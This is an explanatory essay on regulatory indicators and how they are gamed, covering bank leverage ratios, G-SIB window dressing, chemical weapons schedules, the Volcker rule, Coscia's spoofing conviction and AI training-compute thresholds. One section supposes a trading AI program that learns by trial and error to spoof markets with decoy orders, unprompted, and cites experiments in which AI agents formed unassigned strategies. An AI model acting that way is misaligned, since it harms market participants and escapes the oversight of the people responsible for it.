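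A bank can also easily improve its leverage ratio for a day. Investment banks borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over securities for cash and promise to buy them back soon after. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the borrower's balance sheet. Lehman Brothers avoided this by handing over securities worth at least $105 for each $100 of cash. With a legal opinion from a London law firm, it booked these "Repo 105" deals as sales.

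Lehman used the cash to repay other debts just before the end of a quarter, which made both its assets and its debts look smaller. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed again and bought the securities back. In the second quarter of 2008, this removed about $50 billion from the published balance sheet. Lehman reported net assets of 12.1 times its capital, and the bankruptcy court's examiner calculated that the ratio would otherwise have been 13.9. An ordinary repo would have raised the same cash more cheaply, so it is hard to see why Lehman made these deals except to lower the published ratio. No Basel leverage rule yet applied to Lehman. The pressure to lower the ratio came from investors and rating agencies, who watched its leverage closely.

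### Several ratios at once

After the crisis, the Basel Committee kept the risk weights and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent as a backstop. Basel III requires a bank's main loss-absorbing capital to be at least 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets, or 8.5 per cent including a buffer that banks normally keep. For a bank with €1,000 million of assets, the requirements compare as follows.

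| Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8.5 per cent | Capital under the leverage ratio | Capital the bank needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 million | €51 million | €30 million | €51 million |
| €400 million | €34 million | €30 million | €34 million |
| €200 million | €17 million | €30 million | €30 million |

When a bank's risk-weighted assets are high, the risk weights discourage it from taking more risk. If the bank lowers its risk-weighted assets too far, through its choice of assets or model, the leverage ratio stops its capital requirement from falling further. The GlobalCapital opinion piece *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* calls the leverage ratio a back-up and sense check for the models.

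Regulators also restricted the models. In 2016 the Committee proposed that banks stop using them for some kinds of loan. *Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs* quotes Thomas Hoenig, a senior American bank regulator, as saying the models were "usually gamed pretty easily". The rules agreed in 2017 included an *output floor*, which prevents a bank's own models from bringing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights produce €700 million and the bank's models produce €400 million, the bank must use €507.5 million, and its capital requirement at 8.5 per cent rises from €34 million to about €43 million.

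A bank at the floor gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates further, which removes much of the reason to understate them. But a bank whose loans really are much safer than the standard weights imply gets no credit for the difference. The standard weights also determine how much capital such a bank needs for an extra loan, so it regains part of the old incentive to prefer risky borrowers within each category.

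Several measures can still miss the same risk. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its government-backed bonds. It had about $15 billion of losses on bonds that accounting rules let it carry at their original cost, against about $16 billion of equity. The risk weights on those bonds were low because the borrower was unlikely to default. The leverage ratio was based on the same accounts, so it didn't reflect the losses either.

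Stress tests, in which supervisors estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession, are partly a response to such gaps. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to make its test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. Banks that know how the test works can plan better, but they can also shift into assets whose risk it understates, which is why the Federal Reserve had long kept parts of its models secret.

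### Basel III in 2026

Adoption has been slow. The European Union began applying most of the 2017 reforms in January 2025, with the output floor rising in steps. By March 2026, about 75 per cent of member jurisdictions had adopted the outstanding standards or were about to, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

The United States had not yet issued final rules. Its 2026 proposal had no start date, and *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) points out that banks' risk teams struggle to get money for a project without a deadline. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that on 1 December Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly.

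Bowman also announced work on thresholds set in dollars, some of which the Federal Reserve has not updated in forty years. As prices rise and the economy grows, a fixed threshold comes to cover banks that are no larger, relative to other banks, than those it once excluded. The proposal would adjust the figures every five years. The American government also had to raise its definition of a supercomputer repeatedly, but it had no regular schedule for doing so.

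Small American banks with simple businesses may choose to follow a leverage ratio alone, set far above the international 3 per cent. According to Walker (2026), in *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks*, a 2026 change to the scheme made 348 more banks eligible and left only 60 community banks ineligible. This looks like a reasonable trade-off. A small bank saves the cost of calculating risk weights, and the high ratio leaves more room for errors caused by ignoring them.

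### A score for the damage a failure would do

Capital ratios are used to judge whether a bank is likely to fail. Since 2011, regulators have also tried to measure how much harm its failure would do to everyone else. A bank that scores above a certain level on this measure is a *global systemically important bank*, or G-SIB, and has to hold extra capital.

The Basel Committee's score has five equally weighted categories. Within each category, the Committee takes one or more indicators, such as the face value of a bank's derivatives, and calculates the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. Each 1 per cent share counts as 100 points. An invented bank might score as follows.

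| Category | Examples of what counts | Bank's share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2.5 per cent | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Loans to and from other financial firms | 2.3 per cent | 230 |
| Substitutability | Payments handled, assets held for clients | 1.9 per cent | 190 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value | 3.0 per cent | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | 2.0 per cent | 200 |
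| Score (average) | | | 234 |

A score of 130 puts a bank in the lowest "bucket", with a surcharge of 1 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Each further 100 points moves the bank up a bucket, and the surcharge rises to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and finally 3.5 per cent. The example bank is just inside the second bucket. Supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores below 130.

The list published in November 2025 had 29 banks. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* reports that Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up from the second bucket to the third, and that Deutsche Bank moved down to the first. A year later, according to Mok's *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* (2026), the Chinese banks' combined scores passed those of the American banks for the first time, partly because the American scores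 for size and substitutability fell.

The score is based on each bank's share of the total across banks, so it ranks banks against one another and does not measure how dangerous they are. If every bank doubled in size and complexity, no score would change, though the system would presumably be more fragile. The Basel Committee notes that even correcting one bank's data affects the scores of all the others. The score can also miss a dangerous bank. Silicon Valley Bank was far too small and domestic to be a global systemically important bank, but the American government judged that its failure threatened the whole system and guaranteed all its deposits.

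### Smaller in December

For most of its history, the score has used only figures from the end of the financial year. Suppose the example bank has 4 per cent of the sample's derivatives and 2.5 per cent of the total for each of the other two complexity indicators. If it lets enough contracts lapse in December to reduce its share of derivatives to 3 per cent, its points for complexity fall from 300 to 267 and its score falls from 234 to 227, which puts it in the lowest bucket. It can rebuild its derivatives business in January. With €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €2.5 billion less capital for the surcharge.

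Economists call this *window dressing*, and there is good evidence that it happens. Markus Behn, who led the study of German loans, and three colleagues found that systemically important European banks cut back several activities at the end of the year. The cuts were larger at banks with a stronger incentive to lower their score.

A drop in December can have causes other than a bank managing its score, since trading slows over the holidays and other year-end charges fall due. In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) tried to isolate the part caused by the score, using data that the Basel Committee had collected from banks. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the research found that about half of the year-end contraction was window dressing, with especially large adjustments in derivatives.

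Three banking trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, dispute this and replied that the evidence of window dressing was not robust. They represent the banks that would face more reporting and possibly higher surcharges, which is a reason for caution about their view but does not refute it. The European and international studies both point to window dressing, and holidays do not easily explain why the pattern varies with banks' incentives.

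Window dressing is partly self-defeating because scores are relative. If every bank cut its derivatives by a quarter in December, their shares would stay the same and none would face a lower surcharge. A bank that didn't make the cut would get a higher score. This is much like Hennessy and Goodhart's model, in which everyone spends resources to distort the data and no one gains an advantage. Window dressing also harms markets, since customers have fewer places to borrow or trade when large banks withdraw at the same time.

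### Averages and smaller steps

The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" in its consultation *Global systemically important banks* (2024) and proposed replacing most year-end figures with averages over the year. The Committee saw benefits in using daily figures, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"*.

The more often the figures are taken, the harder it is to lower the average with temporary cuts. If a bank cuts its derivatives by 25 per cent for the last two weeks of December, its daily average for the year falls by only about 1 per cent. If the average uses four quarter-end figures, the bank can lower it by the full 25 per cent by shrinking four times a year. With twelve month-end figures it would have to shrink twelve times, which is costly but possible. To lower a daily average by 25 per cent, the bank has to do 25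 per cent less business over the year as a whole, so it actually becomes less complex by this measure.

Regulators already use averages for leverage ratios, according to an analyst quoted in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing and opened a consultation on the rest of the method.

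Averaging leaves the edges of the buckets in place. A bank with 231 points can still lower its capital requirement by half a percentage point if it sheds two points, while a bank with 280 gains nothing from the same reduction. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed surcharge steps of 0.1 percentage point for American banks instead of 0.5. Banks could still manage their scores, but a last-minute adjustment that moved them down a step would save only a fifth as much capital.

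The United States calculates a second score for its banks with a different formula and applies whichever surcharge is higher. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six American banks now face higher surcharges under US rules than under the Basel method, and that the gap is the widest on record.

One part of the American formula divides a bank's short-term borrowing from financial markets by its risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve proposed dropping that division in 2026. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns. The division favours banks with large risk-weighted assets, and the two banks that raised concerns are much larger lenders than the two supporters. Banks can respond to an indicator by lobbying over its definition,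 as they did publicly in this case, as well as by changing their balance sheets.

Some of the activity that the surcharge discourages has gone to other banks. *As too-big-to-fail banks shrink, non-systemic firms play catch up* reports research by the Bank for International Settlements showing that banks without the G-SIB label had grown faster and taken on more risk than those with it. Almost three-quarters of the banks without the label had raised their scores since 2013. Part of that rise is automatic, because when the largest banks' shares fall, other banks' shares must go up. But these banks also grew faster, and a system with more middle-sized banks may be safer, or the risk may only have moved.

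Regulators could soon have less data. The Basel Committee's 2026 consultation proposes raising to €350 billion the size at which banks outside the main sample must report their indicators. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that this would cut the number of these banks that report by 60 per cent.

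## Laws that keep a test of purpose: chemical weapons, proprietary trading and spoofing

A bank's score for systemic importance is the same whether it holds derivatives for its customers or to bet with its own money. Under some laws, that kind of difference in purpose decides whether an activity is legal, even though purpose is harder to prove than size. Examples include the international treaty on chemical weapons and two American laws on trading, one for banks and one for anyone who places orders on a futures exchange. These laws also use indicators, but mostly to decide where officials should look or what a court may infer.

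### A weapon defined by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research, law enforcement or protection against chemical attack. Even then, the types and quantities must be consistent with that purpose. Diplomats call this the *general purpose criterion*.

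The condition about quantities lets officials check a stated intention against something measurable. A government that keeps a few grams of nerve agent can believably say that it uses them to test gas masks, but that explanation would not be believable for several tonnes. The treaty caps each member's holdings of the most dangerous listed chemicals at one tonne. It sets no numerical limit for most other chemicals, so officials have to judge whether an amount is plausible.

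Inspectors cannot use a definition this broad to decide where to go, because nearly every chemical plant handles something toxic. Chlorine disinfects drinking water but was also a weapon in the First World War, and a visit to a chlorine plant would not reveal what its owner planned to do with the product. The convention therefore includes three lists, or schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover those with wider peaceful uses. The lists determine who is subject to inspection, but a chemical that is not on them can still be an illegal weapon.

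### Novichoks, before and after listing

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, where he lived. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. That summer a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same kind of agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement.

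No schedule listed the Novichoks at the time of the attack. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations, because they feared exposing their sources and alerting people who might want such a poison. As a result, no country had to declare Novichoks, and routine inspections did not cover them. Using one to kill was still illegal because the ban depended on the poisoner's purpose, whereas a ban limited to scheduled chemicals would not have covered the attack.

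Members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, after considering two proposals. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands wanted to list two whole families of molecules. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, estimates that these families contain at least 880 × 880 × 386,760 possible structures, or about 300 billion. Critics objected that some of these chemicals might not be very toxic and that two families might be too few. Russia defined the same two families so narrowly that they contained only seven chemicals, but it also proposed other groups. Members adopted the first proposal and most of the second.

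The new entries took effect in June 2020. In August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. Although the list covered some 300 billion molecules, it did not include this one. The agent's structure combined features of two of the new entries, but the OPCW found that neither entry covered it.

Listing had another gap, because members had to declare their existing Novichok facilities but not those they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia would not have to declare the centre if it was demolished before the new entries took effect.

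Purpose was easy to establish in these cases, because a nerve agent in a perfume bottle has no peaceful use. The dispute was over who was responsible. The test is harder to apply to a chemical no one has used yet. In February 2026 five European governments reported Russia to the OPCW over Navalny's death in prison two years earlier, according to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands* (2026). They said the poison was epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains that epibatidine fits the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical, although many toxins are outside the routine inspection system. Pharmacologists have studied epibatidine as a painkiller, so a laboratory holding a small amount could give an innocent explanation.

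A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which does not depend on the schedules, but governments have been reluctant to do so. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members used a milder procedure to put four questions to Russia about the 2020 poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address them. Kelle, who used to work at the OPCW, doubts that an inspection would have proved who was responsible and expects that it would have divided the members further. The general purpose criterion prevents a new poison from being legal merely because it is new, but enforcing the ban still requires someone willing to make the accusation and able to prove it.

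### Banks that trade for themselves

The Volcker rule, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, bans *proprietary trading*, in which a bank trades for its own short-term profit. It allows market making, in which a bank stands ready to buy from and sell to customers.

Market making and proprietary trading can look identical. Suppose a bank buys bonds for $10 million on Monday and sells them on Thursday for $10.1 million. The bank was making a market if it bought the bonds because a pension fund wanted to sell and it expected other customers to want them. If it bought them because it thought the price would rise, it was trading for itself, and it may well have had both reasons.

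Under the *purpose test* in regulators' 2013 rules, the ban covered any position that a bank took mainly to resell soon or to profit from short-term price movements. Regulators presumed that the bank had this purpose if it held the position for fewer than 60 days, unless the bank showed otherwise. The bank could also rely on an exemption, such as those for market making and for hedging (offsetting another risk).

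The 2013 rules also required banks with large trading operations to report seven kinds of data on their trading desks, including how long a desk held its positions, how much of its trading was with customers, and where its profits came from. A desk that mostly trades with customers and profits from the gap between buying and selling prices is probably making a market. A desk that earns most of its money when prices rise looks more like it is speculating, but it might also deal in rarely traded bonds that it cannot sell quickly. Regulators said they would use the figures to decide which desks to examine further, and that the figures alone would not settle whether trading was legal.

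Banks complained that the purpose test was vague and expensive. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that it would take "a lawyer and a psychiatrist" to analyse every trade. The law firm Gibson Dunn thought this a reasonable description in *Gibson Dunn Discusses Volcker Rule Revisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). It added that regulators never had enough staff to hear banks' arguments against the 60-day presumption, so in practice a bank could not rebut it. This is a serious objection, even from a firm that represents banks, because a presumption that banks cannot rebut in practice is effectively a 60-day threshold.

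In 2018 regulators proposed replacing the purpose test with an objective accounting test, which would have covered any instrument that a bank recorded at its current market value. Banks had disliked the subjective purpose test, but they disliked this one more because it would have included many long-term investments. Regulators dropped the accounting test, which Cleary Gottlieb's *Agencies Adopt Final Rule Implementing Key Elements of Volcker 2.0* calls the banking industry's greatest concern about the proposal.

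The 2019 final rule kept the purpose test for some banks and reversed the presumption, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Agencies Finalize Elements of Volcker 2.0* explains.

| How long the bank holds a position | Rule of 2013 | Rule of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Presumed short-term purpose, which the bank must disprove | No presumption |
| 90 days | No presumption | Presumed not to have a short-term purpose, which the regulator must disprove |

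A bank benefits from the new presumption only if it also keeps most of the risk for 60 days. Otherwise it could hold a bond for the full period but pass the risk to someone else after a week. This condition makes the indicator fairly hard to game, because a trader who keeps the risk for 60 days is exposed to two months of price changes and so has largely given up short-term trading.

The gap is in positions held for less time. To challenge one, regulators now have to prove the bank's purpose without a presumption. If they lacked the staff to hear banks' rebuttals, they are unlikely to have enough to build these cases.

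The banks with the largest trading operations no longer face the purpose test. Securities Regulation Daily's *SEC adopts Volcker Rule amendments* (2019) reports that a bank subject to the capital rules for trading risk now uses the categories in those rules instead. Purpose still matters when these banks claim an exemption, but here too the 2019 rule relies more on indicators. A desk that stays within its internal risk limits is presumed to be making a market. The bank sets those limits itself, though they must reflect likely customer demand. It must also record any breaches and follow set procedures for approving them, according to the National Law Review's *FDIC Approves Amendments to the Volcker Rule*.

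Dan Berkovitz, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, voted against the change. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Volcker Rule Amendments*, Berkovitz (2019) wrote that Congress had wanted to stop banks with government support from taking risks that could lead to another bailout, and that the revision "substantially weakens" the rules that served this aim. The repeated limit breaches at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office partly support his concern, because a bank's limits are useful evidence of its purpose only if someone acts when a desk exceeds them.

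### Orders that nobody meant to fill

The same 2010 law made *spoofing* a crime on futures exchanges. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A spoofer places large orders to give a false impression of supply or demand, trades at the resulting price, and cancels the large orders before anyone can accept them.

Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under this law, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the appeals judge Kenneth Ripple describes one round of his trading in copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper at a later date. Coscia's program offered to sell five contracts at 32,755, slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750, which made demand appear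 to be rising, and someone bought his five contracts. The program then did the reverse, placing a small order to buy at 32,750 and large orders to sell 184 contracts, which pushed the price down. Once it had bought five contracts, it cancelled the large orders.

The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's program repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made him $1.4 million.

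Cancelling orders is not suspicious in itself. Coscia's lawyers argued that high-frequency traders, who use computers to trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98 per cent of their orders. A limit on cancellations would therefore catch most of the industry. Prosecutors relied instead on differences between Coscia's large orders and his small ones, and between his orders and other people's.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
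|---|---|---|
| Share filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08 per cent | 35.61 per cent of his small orders |
| Share filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5 per cent | About 52 per cent of his small orders |
| Share open for more than one second | 0.57 per cent | 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

On the Chicago exchange, a small order was about 445 times as likely to trade as a large one. A compliance director at the other exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate.

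Jeremiah Park, who had written the software, also told the jury that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The program cancelled large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, as soon as someone filled part of one, or once the small order had traded. Coscia replied that his orders were real and that anyone could have accepted them. When investigators asked why only the large orders had these safeguards, he said that was just how the program worked. At trial he added that the safeguards reduced his risk.

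The jury convicted Coscia, and he received a three-year prison sentence. On appeal he argued that the law was too vague, because nothing tangible separated his intent from that of other traders who cancel most of their orders. Ripple replied that the need to prove intent narrows the law and so limits arbitrary prosecution. He contrasted spoofing with a stop-loss order, which is an order to sell if the price falls to a certain level. That order may never trade, but the trader wants it to if the price reaches that level. Coscia's program left almost no situation in which he would want a large order to trade. Ripple added that no single piece of evidence necessarily proves spoofing, but that a jury could infer it from the evidence as a whole.

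A calculation with invented figures shows why the combination matters. In this example, 1,000 of a million trading programs spoof. Each row of the table counts the programs that fit the description in that row and in every row above it.

| Evidence | Spoofing programs | Honest programs | Share that spoof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels 98 per cent of its orders | 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.2 per cent |
| Fills small orders far more often than large ones | 900 | 999 | 47 per cent |
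| Its programmer says it was built as a decoy | 450 | 1 | 99.8 per cent |

The fill rates provide most of the evidence for identifying a suspect, but in this example relying on them alone would still give the wrong answer about half the time, and the programmer's testimony resolves the remaining doubt.

In August 2025 the same appeals court rejected the arguments of three former JPMorgan traders and again treated spoofing as fraud, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

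### Replacing intent and proving it

In Florida's trafficking law, the weight of cocaine replaces intent, whereas the fill rates in Coscia's trial were only evidence of intent, so the jury could have acquitted him if he had explained them. The Volcker rule's original presumption falls between these two uses of an indicator.

| Indicator | Legal effect | What the accused can still argue |
|---|---|---|
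| More than 28 grams of cocaine in Florida | Guilt of trafficking | Nothing about purpose |
| A position held for fewer than 60 days, under the 2013 rule | Presumption of a short-term purpose | That the purpose was different |
| Fill rates of large and small orders | None by themselves | That the pattern has another cause |

An indicator used only as evidence can be quite crude without leading to the conviction of innocent people, because they can explain their conduct. It also does not need a threshold. If a law banned fill rates below 1 per cent, spoofers could aim for 1.1 per cent, whereas a jury can find either figure suspicious. Spoofing is also expensive to disguise. Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders, of which about 360 would have traded at the Chicago fill rate of 0.08 per cent. To match the fill rate of his small orders, he would have had to let some 160,000 of them trade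 at prices he did not want.

Tests of purpose create uncertainty and are expensive to apply. A trader with an unusual strategy can't be sure what a jury will make of it, whereas a driver can check a speedometer. Coscia's trial lasted seven days and needed expert witnesses, a study of other traders' orders and the cooperation of the man who wrote the program. Few regulators could afford that for every suspicious trade, and the Volcker rule ran into roughly this problem.

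Goodhart effects can also weaken evidence. Anyone who reads Ripple's opinion learns not to use two very different order sizes or ask a programmer for a decoy. Avoiding the different order sizes makes spoofing less profitable, but avoiding the request costs the trader nothing and removes the best evidence.

### When the trader is a machine

A trading program that learns may start spoofing without anyone asking for it. Suppose a firm trains a program only to make money, and the program learns by trial and error to place large orders and later cancel them, because this moves prices in its favour. Its fill rates might match Coscia's exactly. But nobody at the firm intended to cancel the orders, so a law that requires intent might apply to no one.

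In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs, at least the current ones, do not have intentions as humans do, and that the law should treat them as agents that create risks on behalf of people. In their view, people should not owe a lower duty of care because they use a program in place of a human employee.

They propose two methods that courts already use for people and companies. The first is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to ignore intention and apply an objective standard of conduct. Where the law requires proof that a human acted knowingly or recklessly, courts considering an AI program would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used it took reasonable care. Stricter duties would remain the same as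 for humans, so a company that uses AI to manage clients' money as a trustee would owe those clients the highest level of care.

Their main argument is that tests of intent protect people's freedom. To win a libel case in American law, a public figure must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Without this protection, people would keep quiet for fear of being sued over honest mistakes. A program has no such fear and no political liberty to lose, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, they would ask whether its designers had tested it properly and installed reasonable filters, much as a court asks whether a product has a defective design.

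People who use the program remain subject to ordinary tests of intent. Someone who writes a prompt to produce libel about a public figure, whether true or not, would count as acting with malice. A bill that two US senators introduced in December 2023 took a similar approach to finance. As Ayres and Balkin describe it, the bill would have dropped the need to prove a guilty state of mind for AI-related violations of securities law, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

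This proposal would close the gap for a firm whose program learns to spoof, but ascribing intention works badly for spoofing. A high-frequency program that cancels 98 per cent of its orders will foreseeably cancel almost every order it places, so if the law presumed that it intended to, the law would also catch programs that were not spoofing. The objective standard works better, because a court could ask whether the firm had checked its program for decoy orders and stopped them. But the court would then have to decide what pattern of orders a careful firm should notice, and fill rates would become close to a threshold.

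The argument about liberty also has a weakness. Lawsuits cannot frighten a program, but they can frighten the company that makes it, which might respond by making its chatbot refuse to discuss public figures. People who wanted to know about those figures would then lose a source of information. Ayres and Balkin answer that listeners' interests do not protect a human speaker who knowingly lies, and so cannot justify a test of intent for a program that has no intentions. This does not fully meet the objection, because the rule for human speakers is lenient so that fear of being sued over honest mistakes does not deter true speech. A requirement of reasonable care would probably do less harm than strict liability, but how much less depends on how courts interpret "reasonable".

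The proposal also assumes that there is a person behind every program. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in an article abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that AI agents now act without human approval, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for them. She points out that companies, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. Ayres and Balkin would hold designers and hosts liable as well as users, which covers many cases, but not an agent whose operator a court can't find.

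Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can still use intention as a test when an AI agent acts. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept to a goal and formed strategies that nobody had given them, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. The agent would not become a legal person, and responsibility could still fall on its developer or user. For spoofing, this approach would preserve the distinction between a decoy and an order that happened not to trade. It would also require evidence of a program's goal, and attempts to measure that are at an early stage.

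These approaches would usually assign blame after the harm. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead want developers to design AI agents to obey the law. To obey the ban on spoofing, an agent would have to recognise, before it placed an order, whether it meant to cancel that order. Its designers would therefore have to decide what counts as intent in a program, the question Ayres and Balkin hoped to avoid.

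## Training compute as a legal threshold

Legislators want duties to apply before anyone is hurt, and a model cannot be examined before it exists. The main laws on advanced AI therefore start from *training compute*, which a developer can calculate for itself. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

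Training compute is a proxy for danger because developers who used more compute have generally got more capable models, and a more capable model can do more damage. Neither relationship is exact, and the one between compute and capability has been weakening.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities only after training it, but it has to plan the compute beforehand because it must reserve chips and electricity for months. It therefore knows before training starts whether the model will cross a legal compute threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires officials who review its definitions each year to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. The officials must also prefer definitions that are simple and that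 outsiders can verify.

Few companies can afford to train a model that reaches a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, and a cluster of 25,000 chips would need nearly four months. At 10²⁵ the cost is about $14 million. A regulator using either threshold therefore has a short list of companies to watch, and most universities and start-ups fall far below it.

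*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, described four kinds of threshold that lawmakers could choose from. According to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*, these include the size of the company and the cost of the model, with training compute as the example of cost. California ended up using both of these kinds.

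### How to count the operations

A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. The table compares it with two other hypothetical models.

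| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 600 billion | 30 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time belongs in the first row, so a high total parameter count alone does not put a model over the threshold.

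Under SB 53, the total also includes computation used after the original training run for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). If the original run took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning took another 3 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. That exceeds the law's threshold of 10²⁶, although neither stage would have reached it alone.

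### The legal definitions

The EU targets models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The threshold is therefore a rebuttable presumption, like the Volcker rule's original 60-day presumption.

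The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It considers the model's number of parameters, training data, test results, autonomy, available tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a wide reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. The Act has no revenue test. The Commission can change the compute threshold as algorithms and chips improve, without a new law.

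The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses simpler definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or begun to. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework and send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

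The revenue test measures how well a company can handle paperwork, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could train the most capable model in the world, and the state would not require a safety framework from it.

The bill's sponsors narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must still carry out an annual review, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend a new threshold, which the legislature would have to pass.

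New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two figures as California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, also modelled on California's law. All three states define a reportable incident in the same words, so any gap in the definition affects all three laws.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

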